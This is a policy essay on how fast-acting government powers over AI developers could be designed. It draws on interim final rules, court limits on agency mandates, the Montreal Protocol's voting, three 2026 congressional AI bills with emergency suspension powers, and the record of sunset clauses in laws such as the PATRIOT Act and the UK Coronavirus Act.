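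An interim final rule applies to private companies and takes effect before the public has commented. The agency is supposed to consider comments afterwards and revise the rule if necessary. To issue such a rule, the agency needs "good cause", meaning the ordinary process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often skip the first round of comments. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that about 35% of major rules had appeared without a published proposal, and that agencies did not always respond to comments received later.

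Writing such a rule still takes weeks. On 9 September 2021, President Biden announced that health workers whose employers took federal health insurance money would have to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The interim final rule came out 57 days later, on 5 November, which is fast for a temporary AI rule but too slow for a stop order.

### Mandates in court

On the same day in November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a broader emergency rule. It required companies with at least 100 employees to make their workers get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The rule affected about 84 million people. A federal appeals court blocked it a day later, another court revived it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it again on 13 January 2022. The same day, the justices allowed the rule for health workers to stand.

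Both agencies had claimed an emergency and acted at the same speed. They differed mainly in their mandates. Congress had let one agency set conditions to protect patients in hospitals that took federal money, and a vaccination rule fitted that power fairly well. OSHA's mandate covered workplace hazards, and a majority of the justices didn't think this plainly included a risk that people also faced at home, at school and at sports events.

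The Court has since made such challenges easier to win. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a question of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended a forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. In its 2026 ruling against Trump's tariffs, the Court also found that Congress had not clearly granted the powers he claimed.

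Congress can still delegate. Under *Loper Bright*, a law can expressly leave a matter to an agency's judgement, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court upheld a broad mandate to subsidise telephone and internet services, rejecting an argument that Congress had given away too much power. A law that plainly lets an official suspend an AI model should be much safer in court than an old consumer protection law stretched to cover AI models.

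Vague wording often helps a bill pass. Legislators who disagree about when to stop an AI system can all vote for a power to take "appropriate measures" and leave the disagreement to be settled in court. That may happen during an incident, and a judge who suspends the regulator's order while the case is pending has in effect vetoed it. Clear wording takes longer to get through Congress, but that delay may come when no incident is under way.

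### Treaties that members can adjust by vote

Governments can delegate internationally too. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through "adjustments", which don't need ratification. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, provided it also has majorities among both developing and developed countries. It binds every member, including those who voted against it, and takes effect six months after the official notification.

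Members have used this procedure repeatedly. In June 1990 they agreed to end the main uses of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 2000. In November 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Both decisions took effect within a year. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody can be sure how a large country would behave after losing a vote. But the possibility of a vote presumably discourages holding out, because a government that refuses every compromise may end up with a rule it didn't help shape.

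Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs, six years after helping to negotiate it.

An AI treaty could make the same distinction. A two-thirds vote of members might be enough to update a list of required tests or the amount of computing power at which the rules apply. A new kind of obligation would still need each government's consent. Persuading the United States and China to accept the voting rule would be difficult, because they would have to agree in advance that they could be outvoted.

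### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three proposals in Congress would delegate AI decisions to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act to 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, and Representative Lori Trahan had recently revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift.

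| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What the government requires | Models must meet federal safety standards | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| Party support | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat, in talks with a Republican | One Democrat |

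MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, and the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Under FRONTIER, the company can usually go ahead unless officials object. SAFE, the most ambitious of the three, would have models tested before companies used them internally as well as before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities, or require the company to keep people in charge of AI research.

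FRONTIER's reliance on outside verifiers could recreate the FAA's problem with Boeing. As introduced in July, it required the biggest developers to hire their own verifier. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this kind of arrangement in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to falsely report pollution as just below the legal limit. Other auditors, assigned at random and paid from a central fund, reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Congress could similarly have the regulator assign the verifiers and collect their fees.

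The July version of FRONTIER has the most detailed emergency power, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A verifier who discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

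The July bill would give developers more protection than the AI Kill Switch Act, whose shutdown orders have no expiry date. The Secretary would first have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. A developer could then ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later take the case to a federal court in Washington. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart", with the emergency power as a "big stick".

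The power might not have been much use against the July attack. It applies only to catastrophic risks, which must threaten at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Stealing data from one company probably falls short of that. But the power also covers models that a company uses only internally, so it could have applied to OpenAI's unreleased prototype if the danger had been great enough.

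Rep. Trahan's office also describes the section as the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder for officials to avoid the hearing and the time limits, although they could still cite another ground, such as export control.

SAFE's sponsors promise civil penalties, due process and emergency authority for serious and immediate dangers, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The effect of a slow appeal depends on the decision being challenged. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, a developer that appeals a refusal can't sell its model while it waits, so a slow court hurts the developer. A slow court also hurts a developer that appeals an order to stop, unless the court suspends the order, in which case the delay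 prolongs the danger.

When a regulator's powers take effect may matter as much as what they are. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, a delay Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE's biggest problem. At the rate METR estimated in November, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. FRONTIER's July version gave the regulator 180 days to write its three main sets of rules, including the licensing rules for verifiers. That is very quick by American standards, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

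A regulator can also update the rules only as far as its mandate allows. The July version of FRONTIER applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and let the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten their limits by a vote, and an AI regulator would need a similar power to keep up.

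First, though, Congress has to pass a mandate. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed.

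The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, sooner than any of the three bills could require them to. But Congress has passed no law that would let the task force punish a developer for ignoring the instruction.

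## Do sunset clauses restore the checks that speed removed?

Legislators who refuse to grant officials a new power permanently may agree to grant it for a year or two. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is that a law with a sunset clause ends unless the legislature renews it.

### The same vetoes with a different default

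The three veto players are again at 3, 5 and 8. A crisis cuts public protection to 0, and they pass a law that raises it to 5. When the crisis ends, protection without the law would be 4. The player at 3 now wants to repeal the law, because 4 is closer to 3 than 5 is. The players at 5 and 8 block repeal, so a permanent law survives. But if the law has a sunset clause, all three must agree to renew it. The player at 3 refuses, so the law lapses and protection falls to 4.

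Elbridge Gerry argued in the first US Congress, during a debate over import duties, that without an expiry date the president or a single chamber could block repeal. Congress included an expiry date.

Expiry doesn't always end a law. It depends on how bad things would be without one.

| Protection without the law | If the law is permanent | If the law expires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | It stays at 5 | It lapses, leaving protection at 4 |
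| 2 | It stays at 5 | The players can renew a weaker version, giving less than 4 |
| 0 | It stays at 5 | The players can renew it at 5 |

A sunset clause can also make a law easier to pass. Suppose the crisis will last a year, and the player at 3 adds up the distance between policy and 3 over ten years. Without a law, the distance is 3 in the crisis year and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. With a permanent law at 5, the distance is 2 every year, for a total of 20. If that law expires after a year, the total is 2 + 9 = 11. A player who looks ten years ahead would therefore block the permanent law even at the height of the crisis, but accept the temporary one.

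### For and against temporary laws

Gersen recommends temporary laws mainly for newly recognised risks, because the first law on a new danger is likely to contain mistakes and legislators will know more later. Alexander Hamilton used a similar argument to defend the rule that Congress can fund the army for only two years at a time. He argued that Congress would have to debate regularly whether an army was needed, and that the opposition could use each debate to warn the public.

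The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás applies the argument to new technologies in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which try a rule on a limited scale before extending it to everyone. In both cases, the legislature has to evaluate the results, or it will know little more at the deadline than it did at the start.

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) generally prefers laws without an expiry date. One objection to sunset clauses is that legislatures can easily evade restraints they impose on themselves. ICANN did something similar when it replaced its one-year rule with an interim policy that needed no renewal.

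Another objection is that each deadline invites lobbying. Suppose a tax break saves a company $10 million a year, and the company values each year's saving 10% less than the previous year's. A permanent break is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $100 million, and a three-year break is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = $27.1 million. The company should therefore spend less to win the temporary break, but legislators can ask for its support again every three years. Kysar cites congressional lists showing that 69 tax provisions were due to expire in 2010, compared with 18 in 1990.

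Uncertainty about renewal also discourages investment. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) treats people's expectations about renewal as no less important than renewal itself. Suppose an AI developer can comply with a safety law by building a monitoring system for $12 million or hiring contractors for $5 million a year. If the law is certain to last three years, building the system is cheaper than spending $15 million on contractors. If the law instead comes up for renewal every year with an even chance of passing, the developer can expect to need contractors for 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 years over the same period, at a cost of $8.75 million, so it will hire contractors.

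Kysar accepts that the case against temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments, so her disagreement with Gersen is smaller for a crisis AI law than for a tax break.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, expanding the government's surveillance powers. House leaders had insisted on expiry dates despite the Bush administration's opposition, and 16 provisions were due to end after four years.

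| Date | What Congress did | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Passed the Act | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 |
| December 2005 | Failed to end the Senate debate on renewal | 52–47, with 60 needed |
| March 2006 | Made 14 provisions permanent and renewed two until the end of 2009 | House 251–174 (in December), Senate 89–10 |
| May 2011 | Renewed the remaining provisions for four years, after several shorter extensions | Senate 72–23, House 250–153 |
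| June 2015 | Renewed them until December 2019, but ended the bulk collection of phone records | House 338–88, Senate 67–32 |
| March 2020 | Let them lapse after a short extension | None |

Most of the 16 provisions still became permanent, about four years later than they would have without the sunset clause. But the deadline gave critics some leverage. After the Senate refused to end debate in December 2005, they won a clearer right for recipients of secret orders to challenge those orders in court.

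The 2015 deadline had a much larger effect, because by then the public knew how the government was using one of the temporary provisions. Since 2006, a secret court had let the National Security Agency use it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the provision in 2010 and 2011, when most of the public knew nothing about the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed it in 2013. Hamilton's argument works only if the opposition can find out how officials are using a power.

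The last provisions of this temporary response to the 2001 attacks ended after more than 18 years because the veto players couldn't agree on a replacement. In May 2020 the Senate voted 80–16 to revive them with new limits, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders cancelled their vote.

### Britain's Coronavirus Act

The UK's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after the government introduced it. Most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether they should continue.

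MPs renewed the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. They had to keep all the temporary powers or end them all, and many were uncontroversial, such as those that helped hospitals find staff. By the March 2021 vote, the Crown Prosecution Service had found that every charge it reviewed under the Act's power over potentially infectious people was wrong. MPs renewed that power with the rest, and ministers dropped it late in 2021.

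The votes did help MPs get a promise of earlier consultation. Before the September 2020 vote, dozens of Conservative MPs threatened to rebel because the government kept imposing restrictions before consulting Parliament. The health secretary promised that, where possible, the Commons would vote on major national restrictions before they took effect. MPs approved the next national lockdown by 516 votes to 38 on 4 November, the day before it began.

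The main powers ended on schedule in March 2022, although ministers extended a few for six months. By then the government wanted to end its pandemic rules anyway, so the deadline wasn't a hard test. It also had no effect on the lockdown powers, because they came from the 1984 public health act, which had no expiry date.

### A cyber law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. It has support from both parties and from the Trump administration, but it lapsed when its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025.

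Congress revived CISA 2015, the cyber information-sharing law, on 12 November, six weeks after it lapsed, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, 2025). After it lapsed again for a few days, the president signed a renewal on 3 February that lasted until 30 September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Another stopgap then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

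Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. He wants Congress to add a provision barring officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the law were permanent, Paul would need to persuade both chambers and the president to change it. Because it expires, he can demand something in return for letting it continue, much as the Slovak opposition did with the euro rescue fund.

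In early November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that only the House version of the bill includes the renewal. The groups argue that AI has made sharing more urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack that uses it.

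The damage so far seems limited. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. Retroactive protection can't fully solve that problem, because a company deciding whether to share a warning during a lapse doesn't know whether Congress will protect it later.

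A promise not to use AI developers' incident reports against them would have the same weakness if it came with an expiry date.

### How often do laws actually end?

Starting in 1976, about half of American states passed laws that ended agencies or regulations unless legislators renewed them after a review. Gersen reports that enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews took a lot of work and had few clear benefits. One critic at the time thought the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations. Texas, which kept its system, has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977 and let most of those it reviewed continue.

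Sunset clauses may have more effect than the number of abolished agencies suggests, since the threat of expiry can change how an agency behaves. The Mercatus Center, a research institute, concludes that state legislatures use sunset reviews mainly to bargain with agencies over their agendas. Jones and Quandt (2025), in *An iridescent sunset*, found that reviews of whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, although these varied widely between states. Sunset laws worked best when expiry was a credible threat and renewal was an active choice. This evidence is all about routine government, so it is only a rough guide to emergency laws.

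Routine renewal is common outside the states too. In 2002 Congress created a three-year programme to back terrorism insurance, and it has renewed the programme four times, most recently until the end of 2027. But Congress let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, even though the ban had many supporters. Neither outcome shows whether legislators reviewed the evidence, because a law can survive when nobody examines it or end because one party controls a chamber.

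### Designing the expiry

A short first sunset period limits the harm from a panicked decision. The PATRIOT Act's four-year sunset gave agencies time to build programmes around its powers, which made the powers harder to give up. But if the first deadline comes before anyone has studied the crisis, legislators will vote with the same poor information they had when they passed the law. Six months might be reasonable for a rule suspending one kind of AI agent, because investigators could find out what went wrong in that time.

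Requiring larger majorities for later renewals, as Ackerman proposed for emergencies, makes routine renewal less likely, but it also gives more bargaining power to legislators with unrelated demands. If the cyber law had needed 80% support in the Senate, 21 senators could have blocked it, each holding out for a favourite provision.

Most sunset clauses force a vote but don't give legislators any evidence to inform it. A required evaluation addresses that weakness. British ministers had to report on the Coronavirus Act every two months, but they were reporting on their own powers, and MPs had 90 minutes to debate the first renewal. For an AI law, an independent auditor could publish how often officials had used each power, how many orders a court had cancelled and which incidents the law had missed. Legislators would need that report at least a month or two before the vote.

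Staggered expiry dates would let legislators judge powers separately. MPs could have ended the power over potentially infectious people without taking staff away from hospitals. But 12 expiry dates a year would also create 12 occasions for lobbying, and the legislature may be too busy to review any of the powers properly. It makes more sense to give only a few controversial powers their own expiry dates.

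For a power to stop AI systems, the most important choice is whether the power itself expires or only the orders made under it. In June 2026 Congress let a major surveillance power lapse. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. In April, the Senate had rejected a three-year renewal to which the House had attached a ban on a central bank digital currency (Schmad (2026), in *Trump signs stopgap FISA extension after Senate blocks long-term renewal*). Congress then extended the power for six weeks. In June, Democrats opposed another extension because of the person the president had chosen to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

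The surveillance could continue anyway, because in March a court had authorised it for a year, and the law keeps existing orders in force until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). In 2008 the same court ordered Yahoo to obey a directive issued under an earlier law that had already lapsed, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute.

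Under that arrangement, a company that received an AI shutdown order the day before the power expired would have to stay shut down, but the government could not stop the next dangerous system. If the power lapsed for six weeks in a year, as the cyber law did in 2025, an incident on a random day that year would have about a 12% chance of falling in the gap. It would be better to keep the power and make each order expire quickly, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would.

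Keeping the power permanently leaves the risk that officials will misuse it. Legislators could review the power regularly but let it continue if they fail to agree. But opponents would lose the leverage that an expiry date gives them, so reviews without an expiry date are safer only if courts can cancel bad orders quickly.

### Three years without state AI laws

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

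Under the draft, federal law would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would replace parts of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a change that Trahan's office described as "federalizing" them. State attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

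An expiry date on a restriction usually favours the people it restricts, because they only have to prevent a renewal. Here the restriction is federal preemption, so the expiry date would favour the states. If Congress couldn't agree on a renewal after three years, states could regulate development again, and their old laws would probably become enforceable because preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it. Developers that wanted preemption to continue would have to offer something in exchange, perhaps stricter federal standards. If preemption were permanent, supporters of state regulation would need a new law to end it.

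The sunset clause is a real safeguard, but it did not satisfy the draft's critics. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The clause doesn't address this objection, because most of the harm Carson fears would happen during the three years before preemption expires.

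At the rate METR estimated, AI time horizons would grow about a thousandfold during the three years of preemption, and at half that rate they would still grow 32-fold. State laws that came back into force would also have been written for much weaker systems, and legislators would need time to update them.

Rapid change does strengthen one argument for expiry dates. Suppose new systems reduce the protection that a law provides from 5 to 3, while protection without any law falls to 0. If the law is permanent, the player who prefers 3 will block every update. If it expires, that player would accept anything up to 6 to avoid 0, so the player who prefers 5 could write a renewal bill that restores protection to 5. However, the player who prefers 3 might write the bill instead, or the three players might still be arguing when the deadline passes, leaving no law in place.

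Some parts of an AI law also go out of date faster than others. A duty to report incidents may still make sense in ten years, but a list of required tests could be out of date within months. Congress could make the duty permanent and have the list expire every six months unless the regulator revised it. If the regulator missed the deadline, a stricter fallback could apply until it acted, which would give developers a reason to help the regulator finish on time.

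Preemption of state laws could depend on the federal regulator's performance as well as a date. Trahan has since moved away from overriding stronger state laws, but other members of Congress may try it again. They could let preemption last at most three years, and only as long as the regulator updated its safety standards at least every six months. Companies would find this harder to plan around than a fixed date, but if federal standards fell behind, states could act without waiting for Congress to agree.
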